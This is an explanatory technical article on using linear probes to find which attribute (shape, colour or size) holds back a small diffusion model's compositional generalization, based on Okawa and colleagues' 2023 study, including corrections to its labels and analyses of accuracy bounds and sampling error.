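# Using linear probes to find the attribute that blocks a model from generalizing

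## Linear probes and the task of combining shape, colour and size

Compositional generalization is a model's success on combinations of attributes that were absent from its training data, when each attribute value did appear there in other combinations. An attribute is a property that can vary on its own, such as shape, colour or size. Image generators do this unevenly. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from Stable Diffusion v2.1, an openly available text-to-image model. The model produced lizards and goldfish in whatever colour the prompt named, but with pandas it changed the background or the lighting rather than the animal.

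Cases like the panda are hard to learn much from because researchers seldom know which combinations a web-scale training set contained. Large generators are also fairly good at single attributes. *VSC* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored about 0.95 for colour and 0.85 for shape in a test that generated ten images for every attribute-object pair in a standard benchmark. The puzzle is clearer in a small model whose training data researchers control completely.

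Okawa and colleagues built such a case. Each picture in their data set measures 28 by 28 pixels and shows one object on a blank background: a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. They trained a model on large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. For much of its training this model could draw blue objects, small objects and triangles, and still failed when they requested a small blue triangle. To find out which attribute was at fault, they trained a separate simple classifier for shape, for colour and for size, and applied all three at many points in training. The attribute whose low accuracy caps accuracy on the whole combination is the limiting attribute, which they call a concept bottleneck. (*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) uses a similar name for something different, networks built to predict through named concepts, such as arthritis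 severity by way of "bone spurs".)

### The eight combinations as a cube

Three attributes with two values each give eight combinations, each labelled with three binary digits. The first digit stands for shape (0 circle, 1 triangle), the second for size (0 large, 1 small) and the third for colour (0 red, 1 blue). A large red circle is 000 and a small blue triangle is 111. Okawa and colleagues use this order when they report results, but their released code and a few labels elsewhere in their paper swap the last two digits, so anyone checking numbers against the original has to check which order applies.

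The eight labels fit on the corners of a cube:

```
          011 ----------- 111
         / |             / |
      001 ----------- 101  |
       |   |           |   |
       |  010 ---------|- 110
       | /             | /
      000 ----------- 100
```

Every edge changes exactly one attribute. A step to the right turns a circle into a triangle, a step towards the back turns large into small, and a step up turns red into blue.

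Concept distance is the number of attributes in which two combinations differ. For combinations C and C′ with values cᵢ and c′ᵢ, it is d(C, C′) = Σᵢ I(cᵢ ≠ c′ᵢ), where I equals 1 if the values differ and 0 if they match. On the cube, it is the number of edges on the shortest path between two corners, so the distance from 000 to 111 is 3. The distance that matters for generalization is the one to the nearest combination in the training set.

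| Label | Combination | In the training set | Distance to nearest training combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | large red circle | yes | 0 |
| 100 | large red triangle | yes | 0 |
| 010 | small red circle | yes | 0 |
| 001 | large blue circle | yes | 0 |
| 110 | small red triangle | no | 1 |
| 101 | large blue triangle | no | 1 |
| 011 | small blue circle | no | 1 |
| 111 | small blue triangle | no | 2 |

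The last four rows are held-out combinations. A combination is held out if it is missing from the training set but each of its values appears there in other combinations. If the training set had contained nothing blue, a failure at 111 would be unsurprising, because the model would never have seen that colour.

The training corners are also symmetrical, since blue, small and triangle each appear in one of the four. If each corner supplies the same number of images, concept distance gives no reason to expect colour to cause more trouble than size. Okawa and colleagues call concept distance a "null model" because it counts every attribute equally, however its values look in an image. A limiting attribute departs from that null model, so finding one requires measuring each attribute separately.

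### How a conditional diffusion model draws

The model in the 2023 study is a diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise. Training adds random noise ε to a real image x₀, in an amount that depends on a step number t. The network then predicts the noise from the noisy image xₜ, the step number and the conditioning V, which specifies what to draw. Training lowers the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, V)‖², averaged over images, steps and draws of noise, where ε_θ is the network's prediction. To make a new image, a sampling program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time; Okawa and colleagues tried between 100 and 400 steps. Here V is the list of three attribute values, whereas in a text-to-image model it comes from a text encoder that converts the prompt into numbers. An embedding layer turns the list into a vector, and the network joins this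 vector to its image features at each stage of its second half, where it builds the image back up to full resolution.

The researcher can then request a held-out combination by supplying 111, a list that never occurred in training. But the loss has no separate terms for shape, colour and size, so it can fall steadily without showing which attribute is wrong in the pictures. Researchers need another tool to identify that attribute.

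### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe is a classifier or regression that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. A researcher trains it to predict an attribute while the model under study stays fixed. For an input vector h, the classifier version computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W holds one row of weights for each value of the attribute, and b holds one constant for each value. Together they give every value a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

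Suppose a layer has two units, h = (h₁, h₂), and a colour probe has weights (1, −1) and constant 0 for red, and weights (−1, 2) and constant −1 for blue. An image that produces h = (1, 2) gets a red score of 1 − 2 = −1 and a blue score of −1 + 4 − 1 = 2. The probability of blue is e² / (e² + e⁻¹), or about 0.95. An image that produces h = (2, 1) gets scores of 1 for red and −1 for blue, so the probability of blue is about 0.12. The two scores are equal along the line 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 1 = 0, and the probe's answer depends only on which side of this line h falls.

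A linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum can pick out an attribute, so it can miss an attribute that is present in another form. Suppose a model represents each image as two numbers, with red images at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and blue images at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The two numbers determine the colour exactly, but no straight line puts more than three of the four points on the correct side.

Training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives the correct value. In the example, the cross-entropy for the image at (1, 2) is about 0.05 if the image is blue and about 3.05 if it is red. Training the probe does not change the model under study. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. However, a probe with thousands of inputs can memorize its training examples, so researchers report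 test accuracy, the share of unseen examples that the probe classifies correctly.

When two values are equally common, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the chance level. But three of the four training corners of the cube are red, so on images spread evenly over those corners, a classifier that always answered "red" would score 0.75 without using any information from the image.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers, which can measure temperature in many places at once without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, their probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they list. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer before it, so the error fell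 because the category became easier to extract with a weighted sum.

Alain and Bengio also used probes to diagnose a network for classifying handwritten digits that they had deliberately made too deep. It had 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, and would not normally train at all. It trained once they added a connection that bypassed the first half of the layers. They expected the network to start using the second half first, and did not know whether it would later use the first half too. When they read the probes again after 2,000 training batches, the bypassed layers had non-zero weights but carried no useful signal. The falling loss had not revealed this.

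The search for a limiting attribute uses the same idea with different labels. Alain and Bengio trained their probes to predict the same classes as the network, but pointed out that probes could be trained to predict any other factor from any part of a model. Researchers studying language models widely adopted this approach, and Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) covers both their work and the method's shortcomings. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) adds to the doubts by showing that linear probes can be accurate even when trained on random features, if there are enough of them.

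### Three places to read an attribute

A classifier can predict an attribute from the conditioning embedding, the network's hidden activations or the finished image, and a low score means something different for each.

Before the generator starts work, an encoder turns the request into a vector called the conditioning embedding. Researchers can probe this embedding to check whether the request reached the generator intact. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, did this with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and whose text encoder supplies the conditioning in the first version of Stable Diffusion. They used descriptions and pictures of two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube, and trained one linear probe per object to classify its colour as one of eight. They tested the probes only on pairings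 of colour and object that were absent from training. On simple rendered scenes, accuracy reached 1.00 for text embeddings and 0.96 for image embeddings, against a chance level of about 0.12. The text encoder preserves each object's colour, at least with captions this simple. Okawa and colleagues had conditioned on attribute lists instead of text because a text encoder might fail to keep the attributes apart.

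An internal probe is a linear probe that reads a network's hidden activations, showing what information is available at a given layer and moment. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained internal probes on the first version of Stable Diffusion as it generated images in 15 denoising steps. The probes predicted whether each pixel would belong to the main object or the background in the finished image. They measured the overlap between the predicted and actual object with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). At the last step the probes averaged 0.85, while probes on the same network with random weights reached at most 0.30. A probe could already outline the object at the second step, when an object detector found nothing in the noisy image decoded from that step.

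That last comparison favours the probe, which Chen and colleagues had trained for this job, whereas the detector was an off-the-shelf program run on noise. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using diffusion models that generate human movement. At every step, such a model estimates the finished result from its activations and its other inputs. Ghorbani tuned a readout of this estimate as carefully as the readout of the layers. For a figure's balance, and for whether it was off the ground, adding a hidden layer's activations to the estimate improved the score by at most 0.01. The exception was the rate at which jumping figures fell, for which one model's layers added about 0.08 to R² (the share of variation that a readout explains) early in denoising. A better score inside the network than at its output may therefore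 mean only that the attribute is easier to extract there.

An output probe, which can be linear or nonlinear, reads the attribute from the image that the model generates and shows whether it matches the conditioning. All the probes in the 2023 study are of this kind. According to the released code, each is a single linear layer over the 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 colour values of the pixels. A linear classifier is enough because the images are so simple, and Okawa and colleagues report 100% accuracy for all three probes on test images from the original data set. For photographs of faces they used small convolutional networks instead, which reached 96% for gender, 95% for hair colour and 86% for smiling, so some of the apparent errors in the generated faces must come from the classifiers.

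The images used to train the probes also matter. The paper's main text mentions the diffusion model's training data, while the team's blog post, *Exploring Diffusion Models on a Synthetic Task*, mentions both training and test images, and the code loads all eight combinations. Using all eight is better because a shape probe whose training triangles were all large and red might misclassify a small blue one, and its mistake would look like an error by the generator.

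At each epoch, or pass through the training data, Okawa and colleagues generated 50 images per combination and ran the probes on them. Accuracy on these images can fall below chance. If the model generates 50 red shapes when asked for a small blue triangle, colour accuracy is 0, which indicates a bias towards red, since random colouring would give 0.5. Colour was the last attribute the model got right for the small blue triangle. Because the probes were run on the model's output, this result shows only that the images had the wrong colour. Okawa and colleagues did not test whether the hidden layers already distinguished a request for blue from a request for red at that stage.

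## Finding the attribute that holds back a diffusion model trained on coloured shapes

*Exploring Diffusion Models on a Synthetic Task* compares the problem Okawa and colleagues gave their diffusion model to an IQ test puzzle in which each picture comes with a number and a letter. A solver who notices that the number goes with the shape and the letter with the colour can imagine the picture that belongs in the empty space. Similarly, the digits 0 and 1 have no meaning for the diffusion model at the start of training, and it can learn what each one stands for only from the images that accompany it.

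### The design of the experiment

The team made the data set of 5,000 images with Blender, a 3D graphics program. They represented size and colour as values from 0 to 1, sampled uniformly. The training combinations varied by experiment, and the main experiment used the four training corners of the cube.

The network was a U-Net, a common design for diffusion models. It shrinks the image in stages, then enlarges it, while shortcut connections carry fine detail from the first half of the network to the second. Okawa and colleagues also gave it global attention, which lets each part of the image draw on information from every other part. They chose the network's settings by searching on a validation set, trying batches of 32 to 256 images and layers of 64 to 512 channels.

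The researchers trained the three linear classifiers separately for 50 epochs on the 5,000 labelled images. To check that the classifiers also behaved sensibly on generated images, they averaged the pixels of each generated batch and compared the average with the classifiers' answers. The averages and the answers both matched what a person would expect.

Generating 50 images per combination at each epoch is enough to show a large failure but not a subtle one. If a model gets an attribute right half the time, its score on 50 images will often fall anywhere between about 0.36 and 0.64 by chance. A gap between two attributes is therefore good evidence of a real difference if it lasts for many epochs, but not if it is small and appears at a single epoch.

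### The order in which the attributes came right

The model drew rough shapes and sizes by about the 4th epoch, but up to about the 10th it drew almost everything in red, whatever colour the conditioning specified. Around the 20th epoch it began to draw blue correctly for the held-out combinations at concept distance 1 (the small blue circle and the large blue triangle). It began to do so for the small blue triangle, at distance 2, only around the 40th epoch, and that change was sudden.

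By the final stage of training, the model had been drawing small blue circles and large blue triangles for about 20 epochs. It could also draw small triangles, but it still drew the small blue triangle in the wrong colour. Okawa and colleagues write that the model lacked strong abilities to change colour until that final stage, which understates how well it already handled blue in other combinations. Colour was the limiting attribute for one particular combination, and a researcher who tested colour only on familiar shapes would have missed the problem.

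The team points out that, as a result, someone who stops training when the model reproduces its training combinations well will stop too early for the held-out ones, and the model will fail mostly on attribute values that are rare in the data. The training loss doesn't measure these failures because it covers only the training combinations.

Okawa and colleagues also tested a larger version of the task with a fourth attribute, a white or black background, which doubles the number of combinations to 16 and allows held-out combinations at distance 3. Accuracy again rose first at distance 1, then at distance 2 and last at distance 3. Concept distance therefore predicts fairly well when the model will start to generate a combination correctly, but the team needed the separate classifiers to find out which attribute was wrong until then.

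### Which attribute limits each combination

In an appendix, Okawa and colleagues plot the accuracy for shape, colour and size separately for each combination, next to the accuracy for the whole. They then name the attribute that holds each held-out combination back. With one label corrected, for reasons given below, their findings are these:

| Combination | Label | Distance to nearest training combination | Limiting attribute |
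|---|---|---|---|
| small blue circle | 011 | 1 | colour |
| large blue triangle | 101 | 1 | colour |
| small red triangle | 110 | 1 | shape |
| small blue triangle | 111 | 2 | colour |

The attribute that holds the model back depends on the request. The model tends to draw red anyway, so when the request is for something red, the obstacle is shape rather than colour.

The three combinations at distance 1 each differ from the large red circle in exactly two attributes, so each can be used to compare how easily the model gets those two right. Colour lagged behind size for the small blue circle, colour lagged behind shape for the large blue triangle, and shape lagged behind size for the small red triangle. These results consistently rank size as the easiest, then shape, then colour. Colour was also the last attribute to come right for the small blue triangle, where all three attributes change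 at once, as the ranking implies.

This result modestly supports the idea that each attribute has its own level of difficulty, which carries over from one combination to another. The evidence is limited because it covers only four combinations, and because the team identified the limiting attributes by looking at curves, without a numerical rule for when an attribute counts as limiting.

#### The labelling slips

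The original text of the appendix labels the small red triangle 111, but in the paper's coding 111 is the small blue triangle. The preceding sentence in the appendix lists 111 among the blue objects whose limiting attribute is colour, so the text as printed gives the same combination two different limiting attributes.

The printed label 111 is most likely a typing error for 110. The appendix groups 011, 101 and 111 as blue, and the only digit they share is the final 1. The last digit must therefore stand for colour, so the label for a small red triangle must end in 0. The correction also leaves each of the four held-out combinations with exactly one limiting attribute. This is still an inference from the coding, so anyone quoting "shape limits 111" or "shape limits 110" should say whether it is the paper's printed wording or the correction.

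The list of training combinations contains similar slips. In the December 2023 version, Okawa and colleagues describe 010 as a large blue circle and 001 as a small blue circle, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe 001 as a large blue circle. The descriptions also conflict with the distances. The paper consistently puts the small blue triangle at distance 2 from the training combinations, but if training had included a small blue circle, the triangle would differ from it only in shape and the distance would be 1. The digits 000, 100, 010 and 001 do give a distance of 2, so it seems that the digits are right and the descriptions are wrong, which makes 010 the small red circle and 001 the large blue one.

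This matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment, because a training set built from the written description would be different and easier. It doesn't change the main finding about colour and the small blue triangle.

### Why rarity does not explain the delay in colour

Okawa and colleagues correctly describe red as the majority colour in the training data and blue as underrepresented. This imbalance doesn't by itself explain why colour came last, because the other two attributes also have a majority value and an underrepresented one.

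Suppose the four training combinations supplied equal shares of the 5,000 images, or 1,250 each. Then blue, small and triangle would each appear in 1,250 images, compared with 3,750 each for red, large and circle. If rarity alone explained the model's errors, it should have learned to generate all three rarer attributes correctly at about the same time.

Counting pairs of values does not identify the attribute that holds the model back either. A small blue triangle contains three pairs (small with blue, blue with triangle, and small with triangle), and none of them occurs in any training image. Concept distance cannot identify the attribute, because it treats every attribute alike.

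Rarity can still explain the direction of the mistakes. Training on three red images for every blue one can bias a model towards red in uncertain cases, just as uneven counts can bias it towards circles and large objects. But rarity cannot explain why the bias towards red disappeared so much later than the other two. The difference must come from something other than the counts, and the obvious candidate is how the values look in the image. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* could not test this because it used one fixed pair of colours. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) describes later experiments that vary the difference between red and blue from 0.2 (very similar) to 0.7 (very different).

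All of this depends on the four combinations having supplied equal shares of the images. If one had supplied fewer, rarity could again be an explanation. Okawa and colleagues describe their sampling as uniform, which supports the assumption.

### How many examples each attribute needs

The team also studied rarity directly by changing the number of images for one combination at a time. In one series, they varied the number of large blue circles from 0 to 300. These are the only blue objects in the basic training set, so without them the model cannot learn what blue looks like. In another series, they varied the number of large red triangles, the only triangles in that set, over the same range.

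About ten large blue circles were enough for the model to learn quickly to change colour, but it learned to draw triangles only once the number of large red triangles had passed a threshold. In both series, the model needed more images to generate held-out combinations than to generate training combinations. A model could therefore reproduce a rare value in its one training setting well before it could use that value anywhere else.

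Colour was the slowest attribute to learn in the main experiment, yet here it needed very few examples. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns how long a model must train on a fixed set of images, and the second concerns how many different images the set must contain. A handful of blue circles may be enough for the model to learn blue, even if it needs many passes through the data before it applies blue to small triangles. "The limiting attribute" therefore has no meaning until we specify what is in short supply, since colour limited the model when training time was short, but shape needed more examples than colour.

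Developers often try to stop an image generator from producing harmful images by removing such images from its training data. Removing all of them is expensive and, in a very large data set, probably impossible. Okawa and colleagues suggest that if a model cannot learn a concept until the number of examples passes a threshold, imperfect removal might be good enough, as long as the number left stays below that threshold.

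The shape series supports this idea, but the colour series weakens it, since a threshold of about ten images leaves a filter almost no room for error. A developer would have to know whether the unwanted concept behaves more like shape or colour before relying on the argument, and an experiment with circles and triangles cannot show that.

### A training set in which every small object is a triangle

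So far the model got every combination right in the end, given enough time and enough examples. Okawa and colleagues also looked for a case in which it would not. They trained on the large red circle (000), the large red triangle (100), the large blue circle (001) and the small blue triangle (111). (The paper's text again calls 001 small, but the labels and the results make sense only if it is large.)

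This set contains both values of every attribute. The held-out combinations are the small red circle, the small blue circle, the small red triangle and the large blue triangle, all at distance 1 from the training data. By that measure it should be easier than the basic set, where the small blue triangle was at distance 2. But when asked for a small red circle or a small blue circle, the model drew a small triangle, and more training did not fix this.

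Only one training combination has a small shape, and that shape is a triangle, so the second digit could mean "small" or "small triangle". A model that learns "small triangle" makes no mistakes in training. A person would probably choose "small", since the first digit already accounts for the triangle, but the training loss does not favour that choice. In an earlier abstract of the study, Okawa and colleagues described the general problem as learning and composing abilities when attributes are correlated.

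This case shows that a limiting attribute can be balanced in the training data. When asked for small circles, the model generates small triangles, so it gets size right and shape wrong. Yet two of the training combinations show circles and two show triangles, while only one shows small objects and three show large ones. Collecting more large circles and large triangles to improve the low accuracy for shape would not address the cause, which is the lack of small circles in the training data.

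#### The mirror-image training sets

To see how general the failure was, the team repeated this experiment and the basic one with the cube flipped either bottom to top or left to right. In two of the four new runs the model again drew small triangles instead of small circles, and in the other two it drew every combination correctly.

Okawa and colleagues do not say in words which attribute each flip reverses, but the results allow a reconstruction. In both of the failing runs the small red circle and the small blue circle came out wrong, so presumably neither was in the training set. That is possible only if flipping from bottom to top exchanges circles and triangles, and flipping from left to right exchanges red and blue. On this reading the six runs were as follows:

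| Training combinations | The only small object in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 100, 010, 001 (basic set) | small red circle | all combinations correct in the end |
| basic set with colours exchanged | small blue circle | all correct |
| basic set with shapes exchanged | small red triangle | small triangles in place of small circles |
| 000, 100, 001, 111 (correlated set) | small blue triangle | small triangles in place of small circles |
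| correlated set with colours exchanged | small red triangle | small triangles in place of small circles |
| correlated set with shapes exchanged | small blue circle | all correct |

If the reconstruction is right, the model's success depended only on which shape was small in training. It could not draw small circles when the only small object in training was a triangle, but it had no lasting difficulty with small triangles when the only small object was a circle. This was true for both the basic and the correlated training sets.

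This is more surprising than the original failure, because exchanging circles and triangles changes none of the distances on the cube and none of the counts. In the basic set "small" always goes with circles, so a model could take the second digit to mean "small circle". Something like that may have happened for a time, since shape was the limiting attribute for the small red triangle, but the model overcame this in the original set and failed to do so when triangles replaced circles. The team describes this as a bias towards triangles for small objects. At 28 by 28 pixels a small circle and a small triangle may differ by only a few pixels, which would make them easy to confuse, but that alone would not explain why the confusion runs in one direction.

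So the structure of the training set, which is all the cube represents, does not determine whether a model will generalize. With the same structure, a model generalized under one assignment of shapes but not under the other.

#### The attempt to repair the model by fine-tuning

Okawa and colleagues tried to fix the failure by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, on examples it lacked. They did this three times, each time adding either the large blue triangle, the small red circle or the small blue circle.

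Adding the large blue triangle did not help, and the model still drew small triangles when asked for small circles. This result is less damning than it sounds, because large triangles, however many are added, show only that triangles need not be small. They do not contradict the model's error, which was to treat small things as triangles.

The two other attempts are more informative because their training data included small circles. Fine-tuning on this data made the model lose abilities it already had, such as giving the large blue triangle the right colour and shape. The team concluded that fine-tuning does not fix this kind of mistake.

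The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that adding one combination in this way does not fix the problem. The fine-tuning used a learning rate as large as the original training's, to give the model every chance to change, but a rate that high may also have made it easier for the model to forget. A lower rate, or a mixture with more of the original images, might have corrected the small circles with less forgetting. The experiment does show that the probes could identify shape as the attribute the model got wrong, and that knowing this was not enough to correct it.

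### The same experiment without attention, and with faces

Okawa and colleagues repeated the main experiment without global attention, which mixes information from all over the image and could explain the link between one attribute and another. The order by distance, the late arrival of blue and the sudden improvement for the small blue triangle all remained, so none of them requires attention. The network was still a U-Net, conditioned in the same way and trained with the same loss, so those could still be causes.

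A more serious objection is that nobody needs a model of coloured circles. To find out whether the pattern appears in natural images, the team trained on 15,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, at 48 by 48 pixels. The three attributes were gender, smiling or not smiling, and hair colour. (The main text gives the hair colours as black and blonde, the appendix as black and brown.)

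The results partly matched those for the shapes. Accuracy for held-out combinations generally rose first at distance 1 and then at distance 2. But the model learned to generate one held-out combination at distance 1 correctly before it learned the training combinations, the reverse of the order expected from concept distance. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the photographs, which include more women than men. The model learned to generate female faces sooner than male ones.

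That explanation is plausible, and it shows why faces are a weaker test than shapes. One gender was rarer in the face data, which may be enough to explain why it appeared late, whereas blue was no rarer than small or triangle, so its delay must have had another cause. The photographs also differ in many ways that the three attributes do not cover, such as pose, age and lighting.

Not every combination reached full accuracy, which the team attributed to limited training time. Classifier errors may be part of the reason, since the classifiers made mistakes even on real photographs. If those errors are independent, all three classifiers will be right together for only about 78% of real faces. A generator that produced perfect photographs would then score about 0.78 on the combination, and smiling would look like the limiting attribute because its classifier is the least accurate. The true ceiling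 could be higher or lower, because generated faces may be easier or harder to classify than real ones. This problem does not arise with the coloured shapes, whose classifiers made no errors on test images.

Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their observations directly to large modern generators, and offer them as hypotheses for others to test there. They compare their small model to laboratory animals, whose neural mechanisms doctors cannot simply assume are present in human patients.

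## How accuracy on single attributes limits accuracy on the combination

A picture of a small blue triangle is right only if its shape, size and colour are all right. Joint accuracy is the share of generated pictures that meet this condition. Okawa and colleagues inferred what limited joint accuracy by comparing the separate accuracies for shape, size and colour. How much can be inferred this way depends on how tightly the separate accuracies constrain the joint one.

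### The bounds on joint accuracy

Let a₁, …, aₙ be the accuracies on n attributes and J the joint accuracy. Every picture that is right in all respects has the right colour, so J cannot exceed the accuracy for colour, and the same holds for shape and size. To find the lower limit, count the mistakes. Attribute i is wrong in a share 1 − aᵢ of the pictures, and mistakes spoil the most pictures when no picture contains two of them. Subtracting the sum of these shares from 1 gives

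max(0, a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ J ≤ min(a₁, …, aₙ)

The product of the accuracies always lies between these limits. J equals the product when the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one attribute doesn't change the probability of mistakes in the others. If the errors are not independent, J can equal the product only by coincidence.

Suppose a model gets shape right in 98% of its pictures, size in 95% and colour in 20%. The table shows how joint accuracy would change if one attribute became perfect and the other two stayed the same.

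| Change | Lower limit | Product | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| shape perfect | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| size perfect | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| colour perfect | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Colour is the limiting attribute here. Perfect accuracy on colour would raise the joint accuracy to at least 0.93, while perfect accuracy on both shape and size could not raise it above 0.20. These bounds hold even if the errors are not independent.

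The bounds are less helpful when two attributes are equally weak. Suppose a model is asked for a large blue triangle and gets the shape right in half of its pictures and the colour right in half. It might draw a large red triangle half the time and a large blue circle the other half, both of which are in the basic training set. Every picture would then have one mistake, so the joint accuracy would be 0. Or it might draw a large blue triangle half the time and a large red circle the other half, for a joint accuracy of 0.5. Independent errors would give 0.25. The separate accuracies are the same in all three cases, so we cannot tell from them whether the model ever puts the right shape and the right colour in the same picture.

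### Three ways to compute the score

In their 2023 study, Okawa and colleagues define their score in more than one way. In the main text, accuracy is the product of the probabilities that the three probes assign to the requested values. In the appendix formula, a picture scores 1 if all three probes return the requested values and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average over the 50 pictures. That average is the joint accuracy, although they introduce the formula as the product of the individual accuracies. For the photographs of faces, they did multiply the individual accuracies.

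Multiplying the accuracies on single attributes can give a model a positive score even if it never draws the correct combination. The model that alternates between red triangles and blue circles would score 0.25 this way, although its true joint accuracy is 0. The score based on probabilities can measure partial progress. If a probe gives a purplish triangle a 0.4 probability of being blue, the appendix formula counts the picture as a failure, whereas the probability score is 0.4 if the correct shape and size each have probability 1.

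Chance accuracy is also lower for the combination than for a single attribute. Okawa and colleagues mark chance at 0.5 for a single attribute, but three independent random guesses would all be right with probability 0.125. A joint accuracy of 0.3 is therefore well above chance, even though it is below the 0.5 line.

The face classifiers were right 96%, 95% and 86% of the time. The bounds imply that all three must have been right together on between 77% and 86% of real test faces, however their errors were related. If their errors were independent, the estimate would be 78%, close to the bottom of that range.

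### When 50 pictures cannot rank two attributes

If an attribute's true accuracy is θ, the accuracy measured on N pictures has a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/N). For 50 pictures this is about 0.07 when θ is 0.5 and 0.03 when θ is 0.95. Researchers usually compute a 95% interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the measured accuracy. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent measurements roughly follows a bell curve.

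Fifty pictures can be too few for this formula. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), 95% intervals from tests with 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when the measured accuracy is 0 or 1. If none of the 50 pictures is blue, it gives an error of zero, as if the result were certain. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids this problem. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 0.07 for 0 correct pictures out of 50, and from about 0.11 to 0.33 for 10 out of 50.

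When the accuracies for shape and colour come from the same pictures, only the pictures with exactly one of the two right help to show which attribute is harder. If the attributes were equally hard, which one was right in each of these pictures would be like the toss of a fair coin. Six tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time, and five about 6%.

At the usual 5% significance level, ranking two attributes at a single epoch requires a gap of at least six pictures in 50, or 0.12. The required gap grows with the number of pictures in which exactly one attribute is right. If there are 20 such pictures, the split must be at least 15 to 5, a gap of 0.20. In the earlier example, shape at 0.98 and size at 0.95 differ by only one or two pictures in 50, too few to tell which was harder. Colour trails size by 37 or 38 pictures, so it was clearly harder.

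Pooling ten epochs would give 500 pictures and reduce the standard error at an accuracy of 0.5 to about 0.02, but it would make it harder to tell when each attribute became accurate. Even with more pictures from one network, the researchers could not tell whether colour would again be the last attribute to become accurate if they retrained the network from different random starting weights.

### A toy model of abilities learned at random

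To explain why the small blue triangle came right so suddenly, Okawa and colleagues propose a simple probability model. A task needs n abilities. At every training step, the network has a probability p of learning each ability it still lacks. It learns them independently and never forgets one. After t steps, the chance that it still lacks a particular ability is (1 − p)ᵗ, so the chance that it has that ability is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. The chance that it has all n is

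P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

To find the step at which P reaches a threshold P\*, take the nth root of both sides and rearrange to get (1 − p)ᵗ = 1 − (P\*)^(1/n). Taking logarithms and rounding up to a whole step gives

t\* = ⌈log(1 − (P\*)^(1/n)) / log(1 − p)⌉

With p = 0.05, the formula gives these dates:

| Abilities needed | Step at which P reaches 0.1 | Step at which P reaches 0.5 | Step at which P reaches 0.9 |
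|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 14 | 45 |
| 2 | 8 | 24 | 58 |
| 3 | 13 | 31 | 66 |

Each additional ability adds fewer steps than the last, because t\* grows roughly with the logarithm of n. A task that needs a hundred abilities would reach 0.5 at step 97.

The curve for three abilities has a long flat start. At step 10, the network has a 0.40 chance of having any given ability but only a 0.06 chance of having all three. The chance of having all three reaches 0.50 by step 31. The rise comes late even though no single attribute is limiting, since shape, size and colour all follow the same curve.

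Okawa and colleagues describe the curves for larger n as much sharper. This is true on a logarithmic time scale. On a linear scale, multiplication delays the rise but does not make it steeper, since the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 53 steps for three abilities and 42 for one.

When the abilities have different probabilities, the slowest one determines when the network is likely to have all three, and only speeding up that ability makes much difference. Let p be 0.2 for shape and for size but 0.02 for colour. The chance of having the colour ability passes 0.5 at step 35. The chance of having all three passes 0.5 at the same step, because by then the network almost certainly has the other two. Doubling p for shape doesn't change that step, but doubling it for colour moves it to step 18.

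P is an average over many hypothetical training runs. In any single run, one ability has to come last, and if all three are equally easy, it will be colour one time in three. Seeing colour come last once is therefore weak evidence that colour is harder. The 2023 study provides stronger evidence, because colour also came last for the small blue triangle when the team trained a network without global attention.

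The toy model fits one important result badly. It assumes that "draw it in blue" is a single ability that works everywhere once the network has learned it. The diffusion model should therefore have been able to draw a small blue triangle as soon as it could draw small triangles and other blue objects, but it took about 20 more epochs to get that triangle's colour right. To account for the delay, the toy model would have to count applying blue to a small triangle as a separate ability, and the probability of success would then no longer be a simple product over shape, size and colour.

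### Whether the sudden improvement comes from the score

Okawa and colleagues compare their multiplicative score with an additive one, which gives credit for each attribute separately. If shape is right in 98% of pictures, size in 95% and colour in none, the average of the three is 0.64 even though no picture matches the request. For the small blue triangle, the multiplicative score rose suddenly, while the additive score rose in a smooth curve that the team calls deceptive.

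Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that "emergent" abilities, which seem to be absent from small language models and appear abruptly in larger ones, often look abrupt because of how they are scored. Suppose an answer is L tokens long (tokens are the pieces in which a language model writes text) and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, the whole answer is right with a probability of about p^L. For five tokens, a steady improvement in p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real models.

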